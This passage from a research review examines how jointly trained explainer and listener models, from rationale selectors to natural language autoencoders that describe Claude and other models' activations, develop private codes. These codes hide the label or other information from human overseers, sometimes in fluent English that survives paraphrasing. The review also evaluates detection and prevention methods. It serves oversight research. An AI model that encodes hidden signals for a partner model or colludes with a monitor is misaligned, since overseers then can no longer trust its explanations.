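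The printed examples are mixed. For the premise "A woman in a black coat eats dinner while her dog looks on" and the hypothesis "A woman is wearing a blue coat", the jointly trained explainer sent "woman black". The listener answered "contradiction", as a person probably would. For a premise about a woman riding a white horse inside a fence with a horned cow, the explainer sent "cow horse fence inside", and the listener concluded that the premise entailed "The woman is riding a horse". The message mentions neither the woman nor the riding, but the human highlights for the same sentence also leave out the riding.

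The nine printed SNLI examples show a pattern that Treviso and Martins do not discuss. The five messages to which the jointly trained listener answered "contradiction" had one to three words each, and the two to which it answered "entailment" had four. In one case, the explainer sent three words, "pool swim staircase", for a pair that the classifier had labelled as entailment, and the listener wrongly answered "contradiction". The number of words may have become part of the signal, which people would have had no reason to notice. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, because a single clashing word, such as "man" where the hypothesis has "woman", is enough to establish a contradiction, while entailment may need support for several words. Nine examples are too few to show which explanation is right, but anyone with the full set of messages could check how well length alone predicts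 the listener's answer.

A private code is still the better explanation for most of the gap. When the explainer was free to adapt to the listener, the pair developed some regularity that the listener could use but people could not. Nobody has identified that regularity, however, and part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of the task.

If it was a code, it was not well hidden, because a human overseer would usually have noticed that she couldn't interpret the messages. The annotators ticked the "unsure" box for 65% of the pairs and agreed with each other on only 71%, the lowest agreement for any explainer. The problem was harder to see in the automatic measures. The SNLI messages had a high CSR and ordinary entropy, and they shared more words with the attention explainer's messages than the IMDB messages did (an average overlap of 0.38, compared with 0.20).

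### What could settle it

The most direct test would be to show people the SNLI messages from the pair trained at β = 0. That pair had the same classifier, ban on stopwords and entropy as the pair in the human test, and differed only in how often the explainer saw the answer. If people matched the classifier about 70% of the time at β = 0 and 58% at β = 0.2, access to the answer would be the likely cause. If people did poorly at both settings, the result would be less informative, because an explainer that works out the label without seeing it can also encode it.

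A machine listener that had no part in the joint training would provide a second check. The study already includes listeners trained on erasure and attention messages for the same classifier. If these listeners did no better with the jointly trained messages than with the hypothesis alone, the extra information was probably readable only to the explainer's own partner. But they might also do badly because the messages were shorter than those they had trained on, so a listener with a general command of English would be better.

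*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) proposes a scoring method that would give a code much less value. In its example, a student applying to university studies earlier applications, along with the admissions committee's decisions and explanations, and then predicts the outcomes of new applications. An explanation's score is how much it improves those predictions. A message that only encodes "rejected" adds nothing, because the student already knows that the application was rejected. On SNLI, this method would show whether the selected words reveal anything about how the classifier decides, which the CSR can't show.

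Researchers could run some of these checks without repeating the experiment. The project's code repository, *Sparsity, Explainability, and Communication*, has the trained classifiers for download and offers the 200 annotated examples per explainer on request. No one seems to have directly repeated the joint experiment with new annotators, but later work has applied the idea of adapting a speaker to its listener in other settings.

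In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), the speaker's reward depends on whether the listener recovers what it meant and on how few words it uses. Over repeated interactions, the speakers come to use shorter conventions, as a pair with a private code might. Yet human listeners responded faster to these speakers than to models without this training. Listeners could follow the conventions as they formed during an exchange, while the SNLI annotators had no such history with the explainer. But the speakers weren't explaining a classifier's decision, so the result shows that people can follow some learned conventions, not whether they could learn the explainer's.

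Preference optimisation can also fit an explainer to its audience. Training compares two messages about the same input and moves the explainer towards the one that serves the listener better. If people supply the preferences, the explainer gains nothing from a message that only a machine partner understands. But if they come from a listener model that keeps learning from the explainer's messages, the two can still adapt to each other. Also rewarding statements for being true of the input gives some protection, because the explainer then can't use "yellow belly" as code for a bird with a red belly. It can still encode the label in its choice of which true statements to make.

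## Changing the training objective to rule out codes in rationale selection

Treviso and Martins trained their explainer for an existing classifier, but rationale selection, an older arrangement, has no separate classifier. The explainer selects words, called the rationale, and the listener's prediction from those words is the system's decision. The two models train together to make that prediction accurate. Many papers on the method call the explainer a generator. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained such a pair on the same kind of labelled texts as an ordinary classifier would use, without anyone marking which words mattered.

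The listener never receives the unselected words, so they can't affect its prediction directly. But the explainer reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words the explainer selects. Hiding the unselected words from the listener therefore doesn't guarantee that the rationale explains the prediction, though researchers have often assumed it does.

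### Degeneration

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, use the term degeneration for cases where a rationale encodes the label through trivial features such as punctuation or position. In their example, the explainer selects the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other, so the listener can predict the label from the word's position alone. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe an explainer that selects a comma for one label and a period for the other. Both codes produce rationales that are as short as possible and sufficient to predict the label, which are the only properties the standard training objective rewards.

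Yu and colleagues found strong signs of a code when they gave the explainer a label, which they did because explainers without one were losing accuracy. The task was to decide whether a beer review was positive about the beer's appearance. They trained an ordinary classifier on full texts, then passed its predicted label to the explainer along with the text.

They used two sets of reviews. Reviews in the first set covered every aspect of the beer, and people had marked the passages about appearance. The explainer selected 10% of the words. Reviews in the second set contained only the sentences about appearance, and the explainer selected eight words on average. For this set, the researchers also measured how well a separate model could predict the label from the unselected words. The next part explains the remedy shown in the rows with a third player.

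| Explainer | Accuracy, all aspects (%) | Selected words that people had marked (%) | Accuracy, appearance only (%) | Accuracy from unselected words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.70 | 17.75 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Without the label | 82.05 | 86.14 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Without the label, third player | 83.45 | 86.54 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| With the label | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| With the label, third player | 86.16 | 85.67 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

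Giving the explainer the label raised the listener's accuracy almost to that of a classifier that read the full text (87.59% on the first set and 87.1% on the second). But the explainer selected fewer of the words people had marked. On the second set, the words it left behind predicted the label slightly better than the words left after random selection, yet its listener scored almost 13 points higher than a listener that received random words. This is hard to explain unless the choice of words itself conveyed the label.

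The figures don't show what the code was. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, report that Yu and colleagues found that a period stood for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones, but Yu and colleagues mention punctuation only as an example of what a pair might use. In one case they print, the explainer with the label selected "looks", the period before it, and the word "no" twice from a negative review that called a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross".

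They also suspected a code in an explainer that was not given the label. It tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown", and most reviews of appearance begin with the colour. The pair could have assigned some colours to positive reviews and others to negative ones. The listener's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text. The evidence for this code is weaker, because colour may be a genuine reason for liking a beer's appearance, and the researchers did not test how the listener used it.

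### Predicting the label from the unselected words

Yu and colleagues' remedy, complement control, adds a third model that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. This complement listener trains to be accurate, while the explainer trains to make the ordinary listener accurate and the complement listener inaccurate. The explainer's additional penalty is:

penalty = max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0)

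L is the listener's loss, Lᶜ is the complement listener's loss, and h is a margin the researchers choose. The penalty is zero if the complement listener's loss exceeds the listener's by at least h.

Suppose half of all film reviews are positive, the full text of a review always determines its label, and the explainer selects the last word of positive reviews and the first word of negative ones. From the review about the wonderful leads and the thin script, it selects "tears". The listener can decode the selection, so L is 0. The complement listener receives the other 21 words, including "wonderful", "moved" and "thin", and can also work out the label, so Lᶜ is close to 0 as well. The explainer therefore incurs almost the full penalty h.

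An honest explainer would select all the words that bear on the label. The complement listener would then have to guess, and its loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. If h is no more than 0.69, the honest explainer incurs no penalty. The code gives the same accuracy but is penalized.

The gap in the text also exposes this code. In Yu and colleagues' formula, the unselected text keeps a blank wherever the explainer removed a word, so a complement listener could learn that a missing first word means "negative" without reading the remaining words.

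In the beer experiments, complement control raised the share of marked words back from 68.37% to 85.67% and lowered accuracy by about one point. Two people also tried to guess the sentiment from the unselected words. They were right 63.5% of the time when Lei and colleagues' method had made the selection, and 58.0% when the explainer had the label and trained with complement control. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

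Even with complement control, the unselected words were still quite informative. A review may praise a beer five times, and a short rationale can't include all five passages. On a task of matching similar questions about the Ubuntu operating system, the complement listener did almost as well as the listener (48.37 against 48.55 on a measure of ranking quality). Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of informative words in the questions. Penalizing an explainer for the evidence it leaves unselected therefore also penalizes one that is honest but brief.

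### An opponent that selects words

Chang and colleagues' adversary selects words of its own. Their method selects words to support each label, whatever the review's actual label. To learn which words support "positive", a factual explainer selects words from positive reviews, while the adversary, a counterfactual explainer, selects words from negative ones. A discriminator sees only the selected words and judges whether they came from a positive review. Training rewards the factual explainer when the discriminator is right and the counterfactual explainer when it is wrong. A second group of models does the same for "negative".

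A comma doesn't help the factual explainer, because negative reviews also contain commas and the counterfactual explainer can select them just as often. But suppose "wonderful" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones, and both labels are equally common. If both explainers select the word whenever they can, a discriminator that takes it as a sign of a positive review is right five times out of six. The factual explainer therefore gains from choosing words that are much more common in reviews with its own label.

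Chang and colleagues prove a version of this result for texts treated as unordered collections of words. The proof assumes that words occur independently given the label, and that the explainer selects each word independently. It doesn't cover codes based on word order or combinations of words.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on three aspects of beer reviews and three of hotel reviews. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the explainer selected. The method scored higher than Lei and colleagues' on five of the six aspects. The exception was beer aroma, where its F1 was 40.1 and theirs was 57.3. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because people had often marked passages with mixed opinions, while their explainer looks for only one side at a time.

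The method also changes what the selected words explain, because they show what could be said for a label, which may not be what decided the label in a particular example. It also deliberately selects words to support the wrong label. In a test on hotel cleanliness, those selections led people to the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, often with words about other aspects of the hotel.

### Sharing an encoder

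A pair can also get stuck with a poor selection because neither model gains by changing alone. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) illustrates this with a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. Both models score −1 if the explainer selects the informative sentence and the listener has learned from it, and −2 if they have settled on the other sentence. But if the explainer then switches to the informative sentence, the score falls to −10 because the listener has not learned to use it. To address this, the paper adds a second listener, only during training, that sees the whole text with each word weighted by how likely the explainer is to select it.

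*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) brings in the full text more simply, by having the explainer and listener share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. Each model keeps only a small layer of its own, which the explainer uses to select words and the listener uses to predict the label. The listener still receives only the selected words, but the shared encoder also processes the full text for the explainer, so what it learns from that text affects how the listener processes the selection.

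Liu and colleagues call a word uninformative if adding it never changes the probability of the label, whichever other words are known. They prove that a perfectly trained pair gives the same prediction for all rationales made up only of uninformative words, so a comma and a period could not stand for different labels. Real models are never perfectly trained, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mainly concerns idealised ones.

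On reviews of beer's appearance, sharing the encoder raised F1 from 72.3 to 82.8. In a harder test, the researchers first planted a code by training the explainer so that whether it selected the first word revealed the label about 75% of the time. They then trained the pair as usual on reviews of how the beer felt in the mouth. The ordinary pair reached an accuracy of 87.6% but an F1 of only 8.8, while the pair with the shared encoder reached 84.8% and 51.0. Without the planted code, their F1 scores had been 65.5 and 67.0 respectively, so the shared encoder prevented most of the damage. Judged by accuracy alone, the ordinary pair would have looked better, even though it had almost entirely stopped selecting relevant words.

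This remedy works by making the two models more alike. That would be an odd way to prevent collusion in AI oversight, where a monitor sharing weights with the system it monitors is one reason to worry about collusion.

### Adding noise to the message

Storek and colleagues disrupted the message by replacing some of the selected words with random ones during training, before the listener saw them. They mostly replaced words with low TF-IDF scores, meaning words that reveal little about a particular document because they are common everywhere or rare in that document. A comma, for example, becomes an unreliable signal if it is often replaced before the listener sees it.

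They tested this on film reviews with an explainer based on the language model BERT. When all the explainer's weights could change in training, noise raised F1 from 27.6 to 33.3 and accuracy from 82.4% to 87.9%. When BERT's weights stayed fixed, noise raised F1 only from 30.0 to 30.5. So without noise, the more adaptable explainer selected worse words than the fixed one, but with noise it selected better words. One would expect this if adaptable explainers are more prone to codes, although the results without noise varied considerably from run to run.

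Noise lowered accuracy on FEVER, a task of checking claims against evidence, from 82.1% to 78.2%. It also sometimes led the explainer to leave out common words that belonged in the rationale, such as "film", and could make training less predictable.

Noise should also fail against some codes. The random word takes the selected word's position, so a listener that receives word positions could still distinguish the first word from the last. The method also rarely replaces distinctive words, so a code that used them might survive.

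### Can a capable explainer still encode the label?

The explainer-listener setup still lets the explainer decide first and select the rationale afterwards. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that this makes rationales misleading even when the listener is known to have seen only the rationale. Readers assume that the listener used the words' meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call the rationale a Trojan explanation if the listener used the words' position or number instead.

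Jacovi and Goldberg checked several existing systems by training another model to predict each system's decisions from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without any words. For Lei and colleagues' method, this model was right 69.11% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four topics, where guessing gives 25%. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove that the listeners used the pattern. The pattern could also correlate with the label for other reasons, for example if positive reviews tend to give their verdict at the end. FRESH trains the explainer and listener separately, but the model still predicted the topic correctly from its patterns 35.35% of the time, so some of the information appears even without joint training.

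Sensible words can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it is too short. The explainer has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its training also favours words people would choose, so it selects "disappointed". The listener answers "negative", and a reader thinks the system misjudged a mild complaint, when the answer was really based on the country's name. This is also encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense if the choice of "disappointed" carries more information about the label than the word itself does.

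In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) construct a similar system. An ordinary classifier reads the full text, and the explainer then selects the first word if the classifier's prediction is positive or the first two words if it is negative. In a less obvious version, the explainer selects the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the prediction. A single neural network could learn to imitate the classifier and explainer together, and it would look like any other explainer from the outside.

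Zheng and colleagues argue that complement control would not stop this. The explainer could select all the informative words, plus the first word or two as a signal. The complement listener would then find nothing useful in the remaining text, while the ordinary listener relied only on the signal. But blanks in the remaining text would show whether one or two words were missing from the beginning, so the argument holds only if the complement listener can't see the blanks or doesn't learn to use them. Zheng and colleagues did not test their argument on a system with complement control.

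Their experiments tested whether people can understand the selection. They trained two systems on sentences from film reviews, then replaced single words in the sentences with near-synonyms. People judged that 91 of 100 such changes preserved the sentiment and that the same rationale still supported it. But when a replacement didn't change the prediction, it still changed the selection 33.5% of the time in one system and 22.6% in the other. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples and then tried to match selections to sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. Unstable selections make a code harder to rule out by inspection, though they aren't evidence of one.

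Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the classifier decides from the full text before the explainer selects words that support the decision. The explainer then has no influence on the decision. The researchers verify that the same classifier reaches the same decision from the selected words alone. Zheng and colleagues object that a classifier may respond arbitrarily to a text with most of its words missing. Jacovi and Goldberg try to reduce this problem by also training the classifier on randomly masked texts. They claim only that the selected words support the decision, and give up the guarantee that the unselected words played no part.

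### Codes from clean data

Joint training can turn a chance preference for a word such as "script" into a code. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that this can happen even if the dataset contains no misleading correlations, because the selection process can create them.

In one experiment, an explainer was trained only to select about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A listener trained on these essentially random selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little information about sentiment. The listener did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it was partly memorising. Memorising is still a problem, because an explainer rewarded for accuracy learns from the listener's training score, which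 can be high even for meaningless selections.

The remedy is to train an attacker that selects words or punctuation from a review to make the listener give the wrong label. If the listener has learned that a period means "positive", the attacker can select periods from negative reviews. The listener is then trained to assign both labels equal probability when given the attacker's selections.

This raised F1 over the ordinary method in all nine beer settings, in the best case from 48.8 to 57.8. It also improved the shared encoder, from 50.8 to 57.7 in one setting, so the encoder alone had not removed the whole problem. Mixed reviews cause a difficulty because the attacker can select genuine criticism from a positive review, and the listener then learns to treat that criticism as uninformative. Liu and colleagues show that the listener can still favour the right label, with a probability of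 at least 0.75, if positive words occur at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. Their guarantee that an attacker can find any such pattern assumes the attacker has unlimited ability.

### Access to what the explainer left out

The remedies differ in what they need besides the message, and this affects where else they could work.

| Remedy | What it needs besides the message |
|---|---|
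| Complement control | Everything the explainer left out |
| Opposing explainers | Full texts with known labels, including texts with the opposite label |
| Second listener with weighted words | The full text and the explainer's selection probabilities |
| Shared encoder | The full text and a common network for both models |
| Attacker | The full text, its label and the ability to retrain the listener |
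| Decision first, then selection | The classifier's decision on the full text and its response to the selected words |
| Noise | Statistics on how common words are |

Only complement control has to test the omitted material. This is easy in rationale selection because the omitted material is the rest of the text. When a model writes an explanation in its own words, there is no list of unselected words. The omitted material may be part of the input or part of the model's internal computation, and someone would have to define and collect it before a complement listener could read it. Noise is easier to apply to written explanations because it acts on the message, but the changes would have to preserve the meaning while disrupting any code.

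## Private codes in fluent English: language models that describe activations

In rationale selection, the explainer can only pick out words that somebody else wrote. A language model can write its own explanation, which gives it many more ways to pass a signal to its listener. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained explainer-listener pairs from several of Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of an explainer, called the verbaliser, which describes another model's internal state in English, and a listener, called the reconstructor, which tries to recover that state from the description.

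Anthropic's researchers have read these descriptions while auditing models before release. If the explainer and listener shared a private code, the researchers might draw the wrong conclusion about a model from text that seemed clear.

### From activation to text and back

Suppose a language model is reading the film review about the wonderful leads and the thin script. When it reaches the word "tears", each of its layers produces an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser starts as a copy of this model. It receives one activation, h, in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description, z. It might describe the text as a film review that has turned from complaints to praise and will probably end with a verdict. The reconstructor starts as another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only z and produces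 ĥ, its estimate of h.

Training tries to bring the estimate close to the original:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, after the researchers have rescaled every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The FVE takes the place of the communication success rate and has the same limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss requires the description to be readable or related to what the activation means.

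The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from descriptions to the original activations, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for openly available models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. It receives only a score, whereas Treviso and Martins' explainer could adjust its word weights directly to suit the listener. Having only a score probably slows the growth of a code but doesn't prevent it, because both models still update on every batch.

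Two further measures keep the text readable. Before the joint training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. The verbaliser is trained to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor is trained to recover the activations from the summaries. This warm start alone usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, the pair starts from Claude's guesses about another model's processing, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

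The other measure penalises changes in the verbaliser's writing. The penalty is based on the KL divergence between the verbaliser's current next-word probabilities and those it had after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

Joint training then raises the FVE roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The pairs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, training raised it from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

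### Room for a code

A two-way label such as "positive" or "negative" carries one bit of information. The verbaliser may write just under 500 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a message of 500 can carry at most 500 × log₂(100,000), or about 8,300 bits. Readable English carries far less. But if the verbaliser could choose between two synonyms in even ten places, it could send 1,024 different signals without changing what the description means to a reader.

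Training also gives the pair a continuing incentive to use such signals. Two words are enough for a perfect score on film reviews, but an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 still leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so any additional information that reaches the reconstructor can raise the reward.

The KL penalty discourages garbled text much more strongly than it discourages a code in fluent English. Suppose the verbaliser was equally likely to write "film" or "movie" after the warm start, and now always writes whichever word the code requires. That choice adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence. If the verbaliser now always writes a nonsense token that used to have a probability of one in a million, that adds about 13.8, twice as much as ten coded synonyms. The divergence also increases when the verbaliser writes an honest new observation that it would previously have been unlikely to write,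 so the penalty doesn't distinguish such observations from a code.

In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start for this reason. They haven't seen the problem in their later runs, but they think that enough optimisation would probably lead to steganography, by which they mean uninterpretable strings that the reconstructor can still decode. A human reader would notice such strings at once.

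### Rewriting the descriptions

To check fluent descriptions for steganography, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote them and measured how much worse the reconstructor did. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of steganography. The small networks of Milli and colleagues would suggest a worse result, because joint training after a good start left the teacher's examples as obscure as they were without the good start. But those networks had no penalty keeping them close to their initial behavior.

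Removing contradictory claims from the descriptions substantially lowered the FVE, as did compressing each description to two or three sentences. Both effects may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both rewrites remove information, so a drop is expected. Still, a description that contradicts itself can't be wholly true, and the reconstructor evidently used the contradictions. They might reflect real uncertainty about how a text will continue, or be false statements that help the reconstructor for some other reason.

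Others have run similar checks on openly released pairs. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an uninvolved model rewrite the descriptions from one pair. The rewriting worsened reconstruction only 2.1% as much as swapping in a description of a different activation did. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a single-author preprint, Dingeto (2026) tested a pair for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on web text. With unchanged descriptions, the similarity between the original and reconstructed activations was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

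| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained (%) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing it | 89 |
| Masking function words such as "the" | 85 |
| Substituting synonyms | 83 |
| Shuffling the words | 37 |
| Masking content words | 4 |

The reconstructor therefore did not rely mainly on punctuation, function words or particular synonyms. A code in the exact wording is unlikely to be the main source of the score, although a small one could account for some of the 11% that paraphrasing removed.

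### Shared associations

The verbaliser, the reconstructor and the model under study all begin with the same weights, and therefore the same associations. If the model associates rain with disappointment, then when it reads a lukewarm film review, the verbaliser might write that the film takes place in rainy streets. The reconstructor shares this association, so it would move its estimate towards disappointment, while a person would see only a wrong detail about the setting. This signal would exist without any training, although joint training would strengthen it if it helped reconstruction.

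Paraphrasing a description wouldn't necessarily reveal a private code. "Rainy streets" might become "wet streets", and the reconstructor would still pick up the signal. A paraphraser from an unrelated model family is less likely to share the association, but it would probably keep the reference to rain because its task is to preserve the meaning. Developers could pass every description through several unrelated paraphrasers during training, so that the explainer and reconstructor got no reward for a signal carried only by the wording, but any signal carried by the meaning would remain.

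The objection is more serious if the model under study is disposed to conceal information, because its verbaliser starts out with the same disposition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbaliser may report honestly even where the original model would not, because the reward favours a complete account of the activation. But a coded account that gives the reconstructor the same information as a plain one receives the same reward.

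There is good evidence that at least some of the content is plain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the description of its state at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended its line on the new theme about half the time. In a separate test, an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them. The auditor had never trained with the pair, although it was also a Claude model.

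A description could also sound informative because the verbaliser has guessed at the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this with models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalisers made for the original models, with no further training, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They could not have copied the word from the text, because it never appeared there, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

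### Codes in a synthetic sandbox

To tell a code from an ordinary mistake, researchers need to know what an activation could contain. Dingeto made this possible by training small language models on 120,000 stories, each produced by filling in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The verbaliser reads the activation after the name, place and object have appeared but before the activity and ending, so the activation cannot reveal which activity or ending will follow.

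Dingeto then changed one stated detail at a time and called a detail grounded if the change lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. A false detail can be grounded under this definition. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser's description had the right name but placed her at a market with a mirror and had her go on to paint. The reconstruction scored 0.94 out of 1. Replacing "market", "mirror" or "paint" with another word of the same type lowered the score by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 respectively, while replacing the correct name lowered it by only 0.01.

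The word "paint" is the clearest case. The story had not yet reached the activity, so the word couldn't describe anything in the activation, yet the reconstructor relied on it. The verbaliser had to name some activity in every description, and the pair had come to use this otherwise uninformative word to carry information. Anyone else would read the description as an ordinary sentence with some factual errors. The three rewriting tests would have had trouble detecting this code, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the mirror and the painting.

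Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs of standard training, three using the stories and two using a similar marketplace template. Among the coded details, the share that was grounded exceeded the share that was true by 0.30 to 0.80. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. The share of coded details that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, but the reconstruction still depended on true details. A reconstructor that was just worse should have depended less on both kinds of detail. The result held to within about 0.05 when the independent reconstructor had learned from differently phrased descriptions.

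This is the most direct evidence that a pair of language models with a warm start can develop a private code in readable English. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The target models were tiny, the verbaliser could choose only from short lists of words, and the warm start had trained it to state details that weren't in the activation. Unlike Anthropic, Dingeto repeatedly kept the best-scoring descriptions and trained on those, and describes no KL penalty. But a penalty might not have helped much if the verbaliser was about equally likely to write "mirror" or "compass" after the warm start.

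### A high score from the gist

Dingeto found a different problem with the released Qwen pair. The score depended mostly on the gist of the text, so a description could be wrong about almost any particular without losing much. In an audit of 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of web text, changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. The figure was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

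The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses a good deal. When Dingeto ran a related test on a topic that the activation was known to encode, the test recovered it only 28% of the time. But Dingeto also fitted probes, simple linear models that read information straight from an activation, and they recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist, which suggests that the specifics were mostly missing. The activation did not hold most of these facts in a form that these methods could read, and the verbaliser filled the gaps with plausible inventions rather than hiding the facts in a code.

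Denamganaï's results fit this account. Training an NLA resembles a signalling game in which the listener must rebuild the state from the message. An overseer, however, has to choose between competing descriptions of the state, and nothing in the training rewards a description for ruling out a false one. Denamganaï used the pair's own reconstructor to compare descriptions. It ranked the verbaliser's description of an activation above a description of some other conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. Denamganaï also treated the original descriptions as true, though they may have contained errors.

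Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had seen a weaker version of the same effect. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. The verbaliser also made false claims at about the same rate throughout training.

More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful to an auditor. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on the open model Qwen3-8B. Every measure of usefulness to an auditor improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. They suggest that details more useful to the reconstructor may have replaced details useful to an auditor.

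Adding a judge from outside the pair for the last 50 rounds of training made the claims substantially more accurate. The judge, another language model, checked the descriptions against the text, and the reward rose for true claims and fell for false ones. When the judge took part throughout training, however, the verbaliser learned to write vaguely, since a vague claim is hard to prove false. The judge also can't check claims about the model's reasoning, because it has only the text to check them against.

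### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy leaves the verbaliser and the reconstructor as they are and changes the model they describe. While that model trains, small linear predictors, called heads, try to read chosen facts from its activations, such as the object that a character is carrying. Their errors count towards the model's own loss:

loss = (error in predicting the next word) + w × (error of the heads)

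The heads train the model to keep the chosen facts where a simple probe can find them, and the weight w sets the strength of the heads' influence on training. Dingeto calls the method RECAP and always measures the result with newly fitted probes, because the model might have learned to encode the facts in a way that only the original heads can decode.

In the sandbox, the new probes could read all the chosen facts, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001. New verbalisers trained on these models stated the facts correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs developed a code. This is probably because the warm start had taught the verbaliser to describe stories truthfully, and truthful descriptions now worked. In the ordinary models, the place and the object had partly faded by the time the verbaliser read the activation, which left those words free for other uses. But this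 doesn't explain why making a single fact readable also prevented codes in the other details. Dingeto had expected the codes to move there and does not know why they didn't. The single-fact result comes from one scenario and one run at each setting.

The remedy was less complete on Pythia-160M, a small but real language model. Dingeto trained the model to track which of 64 common content words had occurred recently. Verbalisers named such words correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. False wording that still affected the reconstruction became less common. The gap between the grounded share and the true share fell from 0.42 to 0.33.

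Probes did better than the verbaliser. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in a description with the false word that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the penalty for a random false word, so the score was nearly useless for detecting the substitution. A probe rated the true words higher than the false ones 95% of the time on the RECAP model, but only 51% of the time on the ordinary model, which is about what guessing would give.

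Someone has to decide in advance which facts to keep readable, and the method protects only those. On words outside the chosen 64, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. Keeping 512 words readable raised the prediction loss noticeably more, by 0.14 to 0.20. Developers can't make a finished model readable in this way without training it further, and most of the readability disappears within 250 steps of later training if they remove the heads. The model also doesn't necessarily use the readable facts. When Dingeto altered the chosen facts in the activation, the model's behaviour barely changed.

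Two obvious remedies failed. Training the model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions erased facts that probes could previously read. Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded statements taught it to write its sentences differently, which raised the reward but did not improve an independent count of grounded claims.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

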